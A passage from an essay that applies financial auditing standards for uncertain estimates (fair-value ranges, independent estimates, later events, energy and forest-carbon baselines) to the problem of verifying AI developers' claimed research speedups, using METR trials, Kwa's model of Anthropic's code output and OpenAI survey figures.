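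The developers also had to follow the assignment. In recordings of 54 tasks where AI was forbidden, developers used it on 3 (about 6%). They also used no AI in about 16% of the recordings where it was allowed. The trial permitted this, but it means the figure measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, which may differ from the effect of using it. The written criterion should specify which effect the company is reporting.

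Tasks dropped or left unfinished after assignment are a more serious problem, because their absence can make working by hand look faster than it is. In the 2025 trial, three developers left 7 no-AI tasks unfinished, and four left 6 AI-allowed tasks unfinished. Developers deliberately dropped another 24, of which 11 were too hard, 5 no longer mattered, and 3 had already been done by someone else. The researchers reviewed the dropped tasks, asked the developers about them, and concluded that the assignment had not caused the drops. An auditor would look hardest at the 11, because whether a task is too hard can depend on whether AI is available. Among developers who left no task unfinished, the slowdown was 21%, close to the overall 19%. This result is reassuring for the 2025 trial, but it would not have been for METR's later trial, in which one developer finished none of the tasks assigned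 to be done by hand.

The researchers also had to fill in missing data. Other programmers had not reviewed 27 of the submitted changes by the end of the study, so nobody knew how long the developers would spend correcting them. The researchers used each group's average correction time, then tried two extreme alternatives, adding an hour of corrections to the unreviewed tasks in one group and nothing in the other. The slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the hour. Auditors would like this sort of sensitivity analysis from the fund's managers, and here the study still found a slowdown in both cases.

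The choice of calculation made a larger difference. The plain ratio of average times showed tasks taking 34% longer with AI. The published 19% comes from a regression that adjusted for the AI group's tasks being slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. These figures correspond to speedups of 0.75 and 0.84. Adjusting seems right, because the forecasts were made before the tasks were assigned and so can't reflect the assignment, but an auditor would still ask when the researchers decided to adjust. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes an earlier experiment whose 21% average speedup was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for developers' proficiency and their familiarity with the task.

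Comparing times is fair only if the work is equally good. In the 2025 trial, developers spent an average of 15 minutes correcting their work after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance. They also wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, which was not statistically significant either. All of them said they submitted only high-quality work, but an auditor would treat that as an answer from an interested party. Better evidence would come from reviewers who grade the code without knowing whether the developer used AI. *Echoes of AI* has already used a randomized trial to test whether code written with AI help is easy to maintain.

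Even a careful trial can contain data errors. After publication, one developer told Becker and colleagues that he had misreported his experience with Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the trial, and had used it for more than 100 hours beforehand. The researchers had found a speedup of roughly 25% among developers with over 50 hours of Cursor experience, a group of one. Adding this developer to the group reduced the estimate to about zero. The mistake didn't affect the headline result, and checking the tool's account records might have revealed it earlier.

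The significant assumptions are that whether a task is dropped is unrelated to its assignment, that quality is the same in both groups, and that the tasks and developers represent those the company cares about. A less obvious assumption is that current AI users work as well without AI in a trial as they would if they had never had it. Becker and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may lose some of their skill at working without it. The measured speedup would then include the effect of that lost skill, and would be too high if the criterion's baseline is a company that never had AI.

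### Correct sums, followed procedures and true answers

An auditor who completes one of these programmes could separately conclude that the company calculated its figure correctly, that it followed the procedure it described, and that AI sped up the work by about as much as the figure states. A report that doesn't distinguish these conclusions may lead readers to mistake a correctly calculated average for an accurate measure of the speedup.

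| Figure | Was the sum right? | Did the company follow its procedure? | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Recalculate the average from the individual answers | Compare the question, invitations and exclusions with the written plan | No direct support, because nobody in the survey worked without AI |
| Timing study | Recalculate from the time records and the estimates | Redraw the sample and apply the idle rule to the logs | Support for the time spent with AI, none for the time by hand |
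| Randomized trial | Rerun the analysis on the raw data | Check assignment dates, dropped tasks and recordings | Support for the people and tasks in the trial |

The developers in the 2025 trial also answered a survey question, and their estimate of AI's effect was wrong by about 40 percentage points. An auditor who recalculated the average answer and checked that every developer had answered the stated question would have found no error. A specialist would not have helped, since 34 economists forecast a time saving of 39% and 54 machine learning experts forecast 38%. The only evidence that these estimates were wrong came from the tasks that developers did without AI.

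A comparison group gives only limited support for the answer. The 2025 trial covered sixteen people using tools that are now well out of date, and its confidence interval was wide. Comparing a company with its own past is a weaker substitute, because staff and computing power change along with the AI. The warehouse valuation has a similar problem, since the fund's closest equivalent to a comparison group is recent sales of similar businesses, and there may not be any. The auditor can still give an opinion on the 111 million, because accounting rules define what the figure has to be and the auditor only has to conclude that it is reasonable under those rules.

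A company could survey all of its researchers and put a few dozen of them, chosen at random, through a trial on the same kinds of work. It would then ask those few the survey question as well. The gap between their answers and the speedup measured in the trial would show roughly how far to discount the other researchers' answers. The company would lose some output while those people worked without AI, but an auditor would have some evidence on whether the survey result is accurate.

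## Independent estimates and the width of the reasonable range

Auditors can develop an independent expectation of a figure and compare it with the company's, instead of testing how the company arrived at its own. Under AS 2501, they may use some or all of their own methods, data and assumptions to do this.

For the fund's warehouse business, an auditor might keep the formula and the 10 million of expected cash but choose a different discount rate, or might ignore the cash and work from the prices of recently sold warehouses. The PCAOB's requirements depend on where the auditor gets each input. Auditors need a reasonable basis for any assumption they choose themselves, and they have to assess whether information from third parties is relevant and reliable. They must test anything they take from the company as they would when examining the company's own process. An auditor who uses the 10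 million without tracing it to the leases has an estimate that is only partly independent.

The text of the new standard, which the SEC published in 2019, lists the risk of anchoring on management's estimate as one reason to prefer that auditors form their own expectation. But auditors are supposed to understand the company's process first, so they have usually seen the company's number by then. To reduce this risk, a colleague who hasn't seen the number could choose the assumptions.

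The guidance in ISA 540 suggests that auditors make an independent estimate where last year's estimates proved inaccurate, where the company's controls are weak, or where good alternative assumptions are available. Auditors may estimate just one part of the figure, such as the discount rate. They may produce a single number if they expect little variation, and otherwise a range. They must also avoid doing management's job, because an auditor whose figure ends up in the accounts is no longer independent of those accounts.

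### Pricing services and specialists

For many securities, auditors can buy a second estimate of value from a pricing service, which sells the same prices to all its subscribers. If a fund values a bond at 97 and a service prices it at 95, the auditor has to judge how reliable the 95 is. Under AS 2501, that depends on whether the service routinely prices such bonds, whether its method fits the accounting rules, and whether the fund's managers could influence it. If neither the bond nor anything similar has traded recently, the auditor also has to evaluate the service's method and inputs.

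Auditors can also ask a broker for a quote. The quote is better evidence if the broker regularly trades that kind of bond, has no ties to the fund, and would have to honour the price, since a broker loses nothing by quoting a price that doesn't bind it.

Auditors who use several pricing services need to know less about each one's method, but only if the prices broadly agree, the services routinely price that kind of security, similar securities have traded recently, and the inputs are generally observable. Agreement alone is not enough, because the services could all be using the same model.

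Nobody routinely prices a particular warehouse business, so the auditor would probably use a valuation specialist, either from the audit firm or from outside. The specialist has knowledge that auditors lack, but the auditor still has to judge the specialist's work. The PCAOB tightened its rules on specialists around the time it adopted AS 2501. In *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists*, Griffith expected little to change, because the new rules did not require auditors to learn valuation or make specialists more responsible for the outcome, and could not reduce the uncertainty in the values.

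Speedup figures have no pricing services, but several researchers have published estimates of how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's estimate is 5.3 and Kwa's is 3.5. Redwood also says that the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a figure of around 8. These three figures come from closely related models, so an auditor can't treat them as independent quotes. Redwood describes its formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures model with somewhat different constants, and Kwa took his exponent from Redwood. None of the figures is backed by the equivalent of a recent trade.

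### Ranges wider than materiality

Suppose the auditor of the warehouse business concludes that any discount rate from 12% to 14% is reasonable. The value could then be anywhere from 91 to 111 million. If an error of 5 million would be material to the fund, that range is four times as wide as the materiality threshold. The fund's own figure of 111 million is at the top of the range but still within it, so the auditor can't call it wrong.

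If the fund had used 11%, it would have reported 125 million, which is outside the range. The PCAOB's rules measure the misstatement from the closest reasonable estimate, which gives 14 million. Measuring from the middle of the range would give 24 million. Under the PCAOB's approach, no value within the range counts as a misstatement, so an auditor who carelessly widened the range to include 11% would find none.

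*The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* (Griffin, 2010) reports an experiment with auditors that varied how subjective a fair value's inputs were, how imprecise the value was, and whether the company made an extra disclosure. The auditors were most likely to require an adjustment when the value was both more subjective and more imprecise, but they measured the adjustment from the end of their range nearest the company's value, in line with the rules.

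Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) examined estimates that public companies had reported and found imprecision many times greater than materiality. They questioned whether regulators and standard setters were now asking for more assurance on such figures than auditors can give. The objection is serious because an auditor with a range ten times as wide as materiality can't know whether the recorded figure is within a material amount of the right one.

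Cannon and Bedard (2017), in *Auditing Challenging Fair Value Measurements*, examined real audits from the first risk assessment to the final adjustments. They studied fair values already known to be difficult, so their sample doesn't show how common such values are. Auditors rated inherent risk higher when uncertainty was greater, and the higher ratings predicted problems later in the audit. Specialists found most of those problems, yet companies seldom adjusted their figures. Wide ranges could partly explain why adjustments were rare. An auditor may find a weakness in the fund's reasons for choosing 12% and still have no adjustment to propose, because 111 million is inside the range.

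The IAASB considered the problem when it revised ISA 540. The old standard told auditors to narrow their range until every outcome in it was reasonable, and suggested that a range no wider than performance materiality was ordinarily narrow enough. (Auditors set performance materiality below materiality so that undetected errors don't add up to a material one.) According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2018), the board worried that starting with a wide range and narrowing it, with little explanation of what counted as reasonable, could leave auditors with ranges that were too wide.

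Under the revised standard, a range may include only amounts that sufficient evidence supports and that the auditor has judged reasonable under the accounting rules. AS 2501 has much the same rule. The IAASB expects auditors to show that both ends of the range are reasonable, which supports the amounts in between, so they don't need separate evidence for each one. For the warehouses, the auditor needs a reason to think that a buyer might accept 12% and another to think that a buyer might demand 14%.

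The board did not set a maximum width. Its guidance accepts that a range may be several times materiality, especially in banking and insurance, where the uncertainty can be that large. When the range is that wide, the auditor should reconsider whether the evidence is sufficient and look more closely at whether the company's disclosures convey the uncertainty and the range of possible outcomes. The fund could still report 111 million, but it should tell readers that 91 million was also reasonable.

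This shifts much of the work of informing readers from the number to the text around it. A *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates* (2012) had already recommended something similar, along with disclosing how accurate management's past estimates had been. For a fund, I think disclosing past accuracy is the better half of the proposal, since a reader can do more with a record of past errors than with a warning that values are uncertain. But a developer has no such record for its speedup figures.

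The IAASB (2026) began reviewing the revised standard in February 2026 with a public survey. Accountancy Europe (2026) replied that the standard had broadly achieved its aim of strengthening the audit of estimates. That is encouraging, although Accountancy Europe represents the profession that does the audits.

### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code

An auditor would recognise Kwa's July 2026 estimate that Anthropic's serial labor acceleration was about 2.8 as an independent expectation. Kwa took one number from the company, the eightfold rise in merged code, and supplied the method and the other assumptions himself.

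His model divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else. It multiplies the two together, each raised to the power of its share of working time before AI:

research output = (code output)^0.5 × (other output)^0.5

Both exponents are 0.5 because he assumed an even split. If other output doesn't change, the eightfold rise in code gives his 2.8.

The obvious objection is that more code may not be that useful without more thinking. Kwa tested this with a more general formula that includes a number for how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At 0, more of one is useless without more of the other. At 1, the general formula becomes the simple one above. Higher values mean code can more easily replace other work. For each value, he assumed researchers divide their time in the most productive way, and calculated what would have produced 8 times as much code.

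| Ease of replacement | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Serial labor acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The answer hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so they could produce 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code. Kwa thinks the 0.3 row is implausible, because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. The company could settle the question by measuring how its researchers spend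 their time.

The result is also partly luck. Kwa shows that this assumption has almost no effect when code output has risen about 7.4 times, and 8 happens to be close to that. If the true increase were 3.1 times, the same formula would give 1.9 for a replacement value of 0.5 and 1.6 for a value of 2, a spread of about 9% either way, compared with 3% at 8. The estimate is therefore less robust if a line of code is worth less than before, and most of Kwa's caveats are about that.

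AI may write longer code for the same result, which Kwa calls verbosity. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was 1.22 to 2.57 times as long with it (95% confidence interval). Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than a factor of two at Anthropic. Code per person there was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI was probably writing most of it, and has since risen to 8 times. He doesn't think newer models are much wordier than earlier ones.

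Researchers may also be producing a lot of barely useful code. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. He points out that such code must have some value if people choose sensibly. Someone who can write it 25 times faster than by hand should do so only if it is worth at least 1/25 as much, per hour it would take by hand, as the code they would otherwise write. But people may not choose sensibly, because coding with AI is fun, and Kwa expects this distortion to get worse as the tools improve.

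Correcting other omissions would raise the figure. Kwa assumed that AI sped up only coding. If it also made other work 1.3 times faster, his 2.8 would become 3.2. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2.

Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who co-authored the 2025 trial, accepted that a doubling was plausible but thought Kwa was inferring too much from one metric. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8. Kwa's formula would then give about 1.6, close to Redwood's guess of 1.55 for Anthropic's staff.

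An audit firm would not sign off on the note as it stands. AS 2501 would require testing the figure of 8 because it is company data, and Kwa had no way to do that. He says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Still, he published his method and assumptions in enough detail that anyone can change an assumption and recalculate the result. Anthropic has not published that much detail about its own estimate.

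### A range for the same quantity

Kwa's model can produce a range as well as a point estimate. If verbosity is between 1 (AI's code is no longer than a person's) and 2.57 (the top of METR's interval), real code output increased by a factor of between 3.1 (8 ÷ 2.57) and 8. Suppose also that coding took between 40% and 60% of researchers' time before AI. The lowest result combines the assumptions that reduce the speedup, and the highest combines those that increase it.

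| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Real increase in code output | 8 ÷ 2.57 = 3.1 | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 |
| Coding's share of time before AI | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Serial labor acceleration | 3.1^0.4 = 1.6 | 8^0.6 = 3.5 |
| Speedup of algorithmic research, exponent 0.55 | 1.6^0.55 = 1.3 | 3.5^0.55 = 2.0 |
| Speedup of algorithmic research, exponents 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.6^0.3 = 1.15 | 3.5^0.7 = 2.4 |

The last two rows use Redwood's conversion from faster staff to faster research, with computing power held constant. An auditor could probably narrow the labor range. METR's interval for verbosity starts at 1.22, so the trial doesn't support assuming 1, and replacing it would lower the top of the range from 3.5 to 3.1. Pre-2025 records of how Anthropic's researchers spent their time could replace the 40% to 60% range. The company could measure verbosity by having people compare the length of old and new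 code that does similar jobs.

The exponent, by contrast, would not appear in any record. It describes how much research depends on people and how much on computing power, and Redwood's range of 0.3 to 0.7 is one researcher's judgment. Even if the auditor knew that labor acceleration was exactly 2.83, the research speedup could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1, and research would have doubled its pace only if the exponent were at least two thirds.

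An auditor might not accept 1.15 to 2.4 as a range, because both ends need evidence and there is hardly any for an exponent of 0.3 or 0.7. A valuer with the same difficulty over the warehouses can ask what discount rate buyers would use, since fair value depends on what buyers think. The exponent is a fact about research, and its value doesn't depend on what experts say in a poll. Under ISA 540, an auditor who can't develop a point estimate or range has to consider what that means for the audit opinion.

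Anthropic's 2x threshold covers all AI progress, not only algorithmic research. Redwood's conversion turns the range of 1.15 to 2.4 for algorithmic research into 1.1 to 1.9 for all AI progress, which is entirely below 2. This gives an auditor little comfort, because the model leaves out any help with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the top of the range would be about 2.05.

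### What a wide range can still support

A wide range can still rule out some claims, such as that AI makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive when code output has risen 8 times. If coding took half their time before AI, all their other work, including reading, meetings and deciding what to try next, would also have to go 12.5 times faster. Under Redwood's formula, even with an exponent of 0.7, staff would have to work at least 27 times as fast to speed up algorithmic research tenfold. That is near the formula's limit, since Redwood intends it only for increases below about 30.

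The same approach can test a company's published figure. Anthropic's poll in March 2026 gave a productivity gain of around 4. Code per person that quarter was 5.8 times the baseline, which gives a labor acceleration of 1.4 to 2.9 by the method in the table. Redwood's 1.55 is inside that range, and the poll's 4 is well above it. If coding takes half of researchers' time, and with no allowance for verbosity, a gain of 4 would require all other work to be about 2.8 times faster. The poll could still be right, and an auditor could ask whether anyone's meetings and experiments had sped up that much.

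Changes over time are easier to support than levels, because errors that stay the same in both periods cancel out. If a fund always values its warehouses 10% too high, it still reports the right growth rate. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's code per person went from 2.5 to 8 times the baseline, a 3.2-fold rise. If verbosity stayed the same, labor acceleration grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0. With exponents from 0.3 to 0.7, that implies algorithmic research sped up by 15% to 63%, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but every combination shows one.

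Errors that grow along with the tools don't cancel out when two periods are compared. If AI's code also became twice as long over those two quarters, labor acceleration grew by only 1.2 to 1.3 times. If a growing share of the code is barely useful, the increase is smaller still. An auditor reporting on a change would have to check that the company counted the same people and the same kinds of code in both periods, and would want to sample the code to see what it was for.

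Companies could also report in bands, such as a labor acceleration below 1.5, from 1.5 to 4, or above 4. The range for the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 to 3.5, fits in the middle band. But the range for the first quarter, 1.4 to 2.9, crosses the lower edge, so an auditor would again be unable to say which band was right. Bands work when companies are far from the edges, but a safety threshold is most important when a company is close to it.

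A threshold would be easier to audit if the policy specified which end of the range counts. If safeguards applied once the top of the range for algorithmic research reached 2, Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026 would trigger them, and the company would have a reason to pay for experiments that estimated the exponent more precisely. If the safeguards applied only once the bottom reached 2, the company would gain from leaving the exponent uncertain.

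## Checking an estimate against later events

Auditors can test an estimate against what happened after the date it refers to, such as a payment, a court ruling or a sale. A later sale may be enough to check an asset's value even when the auditor's own range for it is very wide. Similarly, if a company estimates on 31 December that a lawsuit will cost it 4 million, and it settles in February for 4.1 million, the auditor needs little other evidence.

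Under AS 2501, later events count as evidence only "to the extent they reflect conditions at the measurement date". The PCAOB requires auditors to allow for changes between that date and the event, and notes that changes become more likely as time passes. ISA 540 (Revised) has a similar requirement, but covers only events up to the date of the auditor's report. An older edition of the standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 540*, recommends checking against later events when auditors expect a relevant event before the date of their report. This works better for inventory sold soon after year-end than for pensions paid over the next forty years.

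Auditors also have a separate duty to look for events after the year end that the accounts should reflect or mention. This duty is usually called "subsequent events", a name CPA Ireland (2020) also gives to the third approach, so the two are easy to confuse. The FRC's standard on subsequent events distinguishes events that reveal conditions at the year end from events that reveal conditions that arose later. If a company's year ends in December and its warehouse burns down in January, the warehouse's year-end value stays the same, though the company may have to disclose the fire.

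### A stake sold in March

Suppose the fund that valued its 10% stake in a software business at 18 million on 31 December sells it on 31 March for 15 million. The fund may not have overvalued the stake by the full 3 million.

Share prices of similar listed companies fell 10% between January and March. Without that fall, the stake might have sold for 15 ÷ 0.9, or 16.67 million. The business also lost a customer that provided 5% of its earnings. Adjusting for that loss too gives 16.67 ÷ 0.95, or 17.5 million.

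Whether the auditor should add it back depends on when the customer gave notice. If it was in February, the December value was about 17.5 million and the fund was 0.5 million too high. If it was in November, and a careful buyer would have found out, the December price should already have reflected the loss, and the fund was 1.3 million too high. If the fund's materiality threshold is 1 million, its accounts were materially wrong only in the second case.

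The auditor also needs to know who bought the stake and why the fund sold it. A fund that had to raise cash within a week may have accepted a price below fair value. A buyer who already owned 45% of the business may have paid extra because another 10% gave it control. A written offer from December would be better evidence, since it needs no adjustment for later events.

A sale at exactly 18 million wouldn't prove that the fund's assumptions were right. The fund used a multiple of 12 and a discount of 25%, but a multiple of 14 and a discount of about 36% give the same value. This matters if the fund uses the same multiple to value stakes it hasn't sold.

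Even so, the sale is very useful. Defensible assumptions gave values from 13 to 23.8 million, and the sale narrows the dispute to the difference between 16.7 and 17.5 million. It also came in time for the audit. Many American private funds send investors audited accounts within 120 days of the year end, so a sale in June would usually come too late.

### How last year's estimates turned out

The auditor can still use a June sale in the following year's audit. ISA 540 (Revised) requires auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out, or how the company has since re-estimated them. In IFAC's flowchart, this review is part of risk assessment, before any testing. It is meant to show how well the company estimates and in which direction it tends to err. According to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, auditors may look more closely at estimates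 that were very uncertain last year or have changed a lot since.

An estimate that differs from the outcome was not necessarily wrong. The earlier *ISA 540* says this is especially true of fair values, because events after the measurement date always affect the outcome. A provision for a lawsuit is a forecast of what the company will pay, while a fair value is a price on one day. If a fund values a stake at 18 million in December and sells it for 25 million the next November, the December value may still have been right.

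A pattern of misses is more informative than a single miss. Suppose a fund sells ten stakes over three years and, after allowing for market movements, nine sell for less than their last valuation. If the fund were as likely to value a stake too low as too high, nine or more of the ten would fall short about one time in a hundred. The auditor couldn't take that figure literally, because stakes in similar businesses tend to do well or badly together. But the auditor would still have good reason to distrust the fund's valuations of its remaining stakes.

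### What exits reveal about private funds

Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke (2013) studied several hundred private equity funds in which CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had invested. They compared the values that managers reported each quarter with the cash the funds later paid out. On average, the valuations were conservative, except when managers were raising money for their next fund. Values rose during the fundraising and gradually fell back afterwards, and the performance reported during the fundraising was a poor guide to final returns.

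Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019) used a larger set of buyout and venture capital funds and found that the direction of the bias depended on the manager. Some managers with poor results inflated their returns while raising their next fund, but they were less likely to succeed, so investors seem to have detected the inflation on average. The best performers probably understated their values. An auditor who looked only at the average error could therefore miss biases in both directions.

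The companies that funds sell are a biased sample of what they own, because managers choose when to sell and businesses that have done well are easier to sell. Sale prices are therefore weaker evidence about the companies the funds still hold. Buyers of a whole company also pay for control, which a cautious valuation may leave out.

By contrast, in 2024 buyers of investors' shares in the funds themselves paid a little under 90% of the value the funds had stated, according to the investment bank Jefferies. A buyer of a fund share has to pay the manager's fees and wait years for its money, so the discount doesn't prove that the fund overvalued its businesses. Under American accounting rules, the buyer can usually record the share at the fund's stated value. A buyer that pays 89 for a share with a stated value of 100 can report a gain of about 12% the next day. An auditor who knows the buyer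 paid 89 still can't call 100 a misstatement, because the rules allow it.

Private loans can lose their value much more abruptly. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that BlackRock had valued its loans to Renovo Home Partners, an American home-improvement company, at 100 cents on the dollar at the end of September and at zero about a month later, when the company was going bankrupt. If a careful buyer in September would have discovered how badly the business was doing, the September value was wrong. A sudden event in October could explain the whole fall, but businesses rarely go from sound to worthless in a month.

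### A figure with no settlement date

A Level 3 asset usually turns into cash when the fund sells the business or the borrower repays the loan. The estimate can then be compared with the amount received, even if that takes ten years. A speedup figure can't be checked this way, because it depends on how long the research would have taken without AI, and that research never takes place. If staff at an AI company report a speedup of 4 and the truth is 1.5, the next year's events won't reveal the error, because that year's research will also be done with AI. Accountants do report on a few other figures that later events can't check, such as pro forma statements, which show how a company's accounts would have looked if a merger had happened earlier.

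Settlement also discourages people from inflating their estimates. A fund manager who overvalues a stake by 5 million to attract investors will probably have to report a loss of 5 million when the fund sells it. A developer that overstates its speedup faces no such loss and can repeat the overstatement every year.

An auditor can still do part of an ordinary review, because the counts behind a speedup figure have a history. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, and its November report put the October figure at 5.7, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. An auditor could check that the method behind the 5.7 still gives 3.1 for August. In the November report, OpenAI also estimated that, among tasks expected to take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23%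 on their own in March and 46% in October. The company cautioned that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. A reviewer could have the October agents attempt a sample of the March tasks, to separate the effect of better agents from that of an easier mix of tasks.

### Energy savings and forest carbon

Two other fields charge for savings measured against a baseline that never occurred. Building contractors often earn a share of the energy savings from their improvements, and forest projects sell credits for trees left standing.

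Many energy contracts follow the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), which a nonprofit called the Efficiency Valuation Organization publishes. Its basic formula is:

savings = energy used before the work − energy used after it ± adjustments

Suppose an office building used 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the year before it got a new heating system and 850 in the year after. Use fell by 150 MWh even though the second winter was colder. Engineers measure cold in heating degree days, which add up how far the temperature fell below a comfortable level each day. According to its old bills, the building used about 400 MWh regardless of the weather, plus 0.3 MWh for each degree day. The first winter had 2,000 degree days and the second had 2,400, so the old system would have used 400 + 0.3 × 2,400 = 1,120 MWh in the second year, and the new one saved 270. If the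 building also opened a canteen that year, and the owner and contractor agree that it used 50 MWh, the saving rises to 320.

The protocol also allows a more direct check when engineers can easily switch the improvement off. They can run the building with and without it in neighbouring periods and compare the results, much like a trial in which developers do some of their tasks without AI.

Metering matters because forecasts of savings can be far too high. Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) studied a programme that insulated poorer families' homes in Michigan, using a randomized campaign that encouraged some households to apply. Engineering models had predicted more than three times the savings measured from energy bills. An estimate of how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand is more like the engineers' prediction than the bill.

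Baselines for forest projects are harder to establish. Suppose a project predicts that, without it, people would clear 1,000 hectares a year. Satellite images show that they cleared 300, so the project sells credits for 700. If people would have cleared only 400 without the project, it saved 100 hectares and sold seven times as many credits as it should have. The images can confirm how much was cleared, but not how much would have been cleared without the project.

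West and colleagues (2023) tested the claimed baselines of 26 forest projects in six countries. For each project, they combined outside areas with similar characteristics and deforestation histories, and used later losses there to estimate what would have happened inside without the project. Most projects did not significantly reduce deforestation, and the others reduced it much less than they claimed. For the 18 projects with enough published information, about 6% of the expected credits corresponded to real reductions.

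Verra, which registers most such credits, objected to the method. Mitchard and colleagues argued in a published rebuttal that the satellite data on tree cover were unsuitable and the comparison areas poorly matched. They may be right about particular projects, since noisy data can hide a real reduction. But both sides could use public satellite images, whereas nobody outside an AI company has comparable data on its research.

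The building is easier to check mainly because its old bills show how its energy use varies with the weather. Deforestation depends on crop prices, new roads and elections, so the past is a much weaker guide to the next ten years. The building's owner also wants a low baseline and the contractor a high one, so each has a reason to check the other. Buyers and sellers of carbon credits, however, can both benefit from a high baseline, because the seller gets more credits and the buyer gets cheaper ones. In 2023 Verra introduced a method that sets baselines using data for a whole country or region instead of leaving them to each project.

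The baseline for AI research is more like the forest's. How fast a laboratory would have moved without AI depends on which ideas its staff would have had, and old records can't show that. No developer of comparable size can serve as a comparison either, because they all use AI too. But a company can take AI away from some of its staff for a while, just as an engineer can switch off part of a heating system.

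### Withholding AI and repeating small trials

METR's second trial was hampered by developers who refused to work without AI or held back tasks. A company can choose and assign the tasks itself, and the test need not take much staff time. Suppose a company with 500 researchers takes 80 ordinary tasks each quarter and has staff do 40 of them, chosen at random, without AI. If each task takes 8 hours by hand and 4 with AI, the company loses 160 of its roughly 240,000 researcher hours that quarter.

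Such a small trial gives an imprecise answer because task times vary widely. Plausibly a third of tasks take less than 0.4 times or more than 2.7 times as long as a typical task. If so, a trial of 40 tasks on each side that measured a speedup of 2 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.1. Combining four quarters would narrow it to about 1.6 to 2.5, but only if the speedup stayed the same all year. In METR's survey, the median gain in value went from 1.3 to 2 in the year to March 2026, so a figure combined over a year could be out of date.

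Even a precise trial would not measure the company's whole speedup. Someone who works without AI for a day still uses tools that AI helped build and asks colleagues who have AI, so they work faster than they would in a company without AI. This makes the measured speedup too low. They may also be out of practice at working without AI, which would make it too high.

Repeated trials would still be the best substitute, because in a trial someone actually does the work without AI. They could also show whether a company's other methods are drifting. If the trial figure stays near 1.5 for a year while the survey figure goes from 2 to 4, the survey is probably measuring something else.

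### Comparing a forecast with next year's answers

Respondents to METR's survey (2026) forecast a median gain in value of 2.5 for March 2027. Asking them again then would resemble a retrospective review, but a new median of 2.5 would show only that people can predict their own answers. Both figures could still be twice the true value. Similarly, a fund that correctly forecasts its own valuation for next year hasn't shown that anyone would pay that price.

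An auditor would learn more from a mismatch between the original and later answers than from a match. Suppose the same people say in 2027 that their gain in March 2026 was 1.5, though at the time they said 2. At least one answer is wrong, and the gap gives a rough idea of how much such answers can change when the facts haven't. The later survey would need to ask the same people and use the same wording. But METR defined value by what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and leaders' views may change in a year.

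Another approach is to ask what people would give up to keep AI, as METR's survey did with a hypothetical question. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff similar questions about what they would sacrifice to avoid losing the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount and, to a separate question, 30% of its computing power. OpenAI presented these answers as an indication of how much researchers value the agents, but they also imply a speedup.

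Someone who would give up 40% of the team, and no more, thinks that 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them. That is a parallel labor acceleration of 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7. The computing answer needs Redwood's formula. If a team with agents and 70% of its computing power does as much research as a team with all of it and no agents, then:

(serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1

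This gives a serial labor acceleration of about 1.3. The two results are fairly consistent, since it takes a larger increase in staff than in speed to get the same work done. They are much lower than the 4 in Anthropic's poll. But some respondents may have assumed they could still use older agents, which would make the trade-off a comparison with weaker AI rather than no AI. Others may have counted the agents' own computing power, or thought mostly about the disruption of losing colleagues for three months.

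A company could get something closer to a settlement by carrying out a few of the hypothetical trades. It could pick some teams at random, let half keep their agents but with 30% less computing power, and have the other half work without agents but with all their computing power. If the survey answers are right, the two groups should do about equally well. Someone would still have to judge how much each team achieved, but the company would have observed both sides of the comparison.

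Outsiders can also check a claim about overall progress, because a developer that says AI has doubled its pace should usually be able to show that its models are improving faster. According to the Russian article, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose at 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, while agent-workdays per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7. OpenAI has not claimed a doubling, so these figures don't contradict the company. The comparison also can't isolate AI's contribution, because computing power grew as well and discoveries may be getting harder to make.

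### OpenAI's restrictions as a natural experiment

Companies sometimes lose access to AI unexpectedly, through an outage, a ban or a security incident. If some staff lose their tools while similar colleagues keep them, the difference in what they achieve is evidence of what the tools were worth. Researchers call this a natural experiment. OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 look at first like a large natural experiment.

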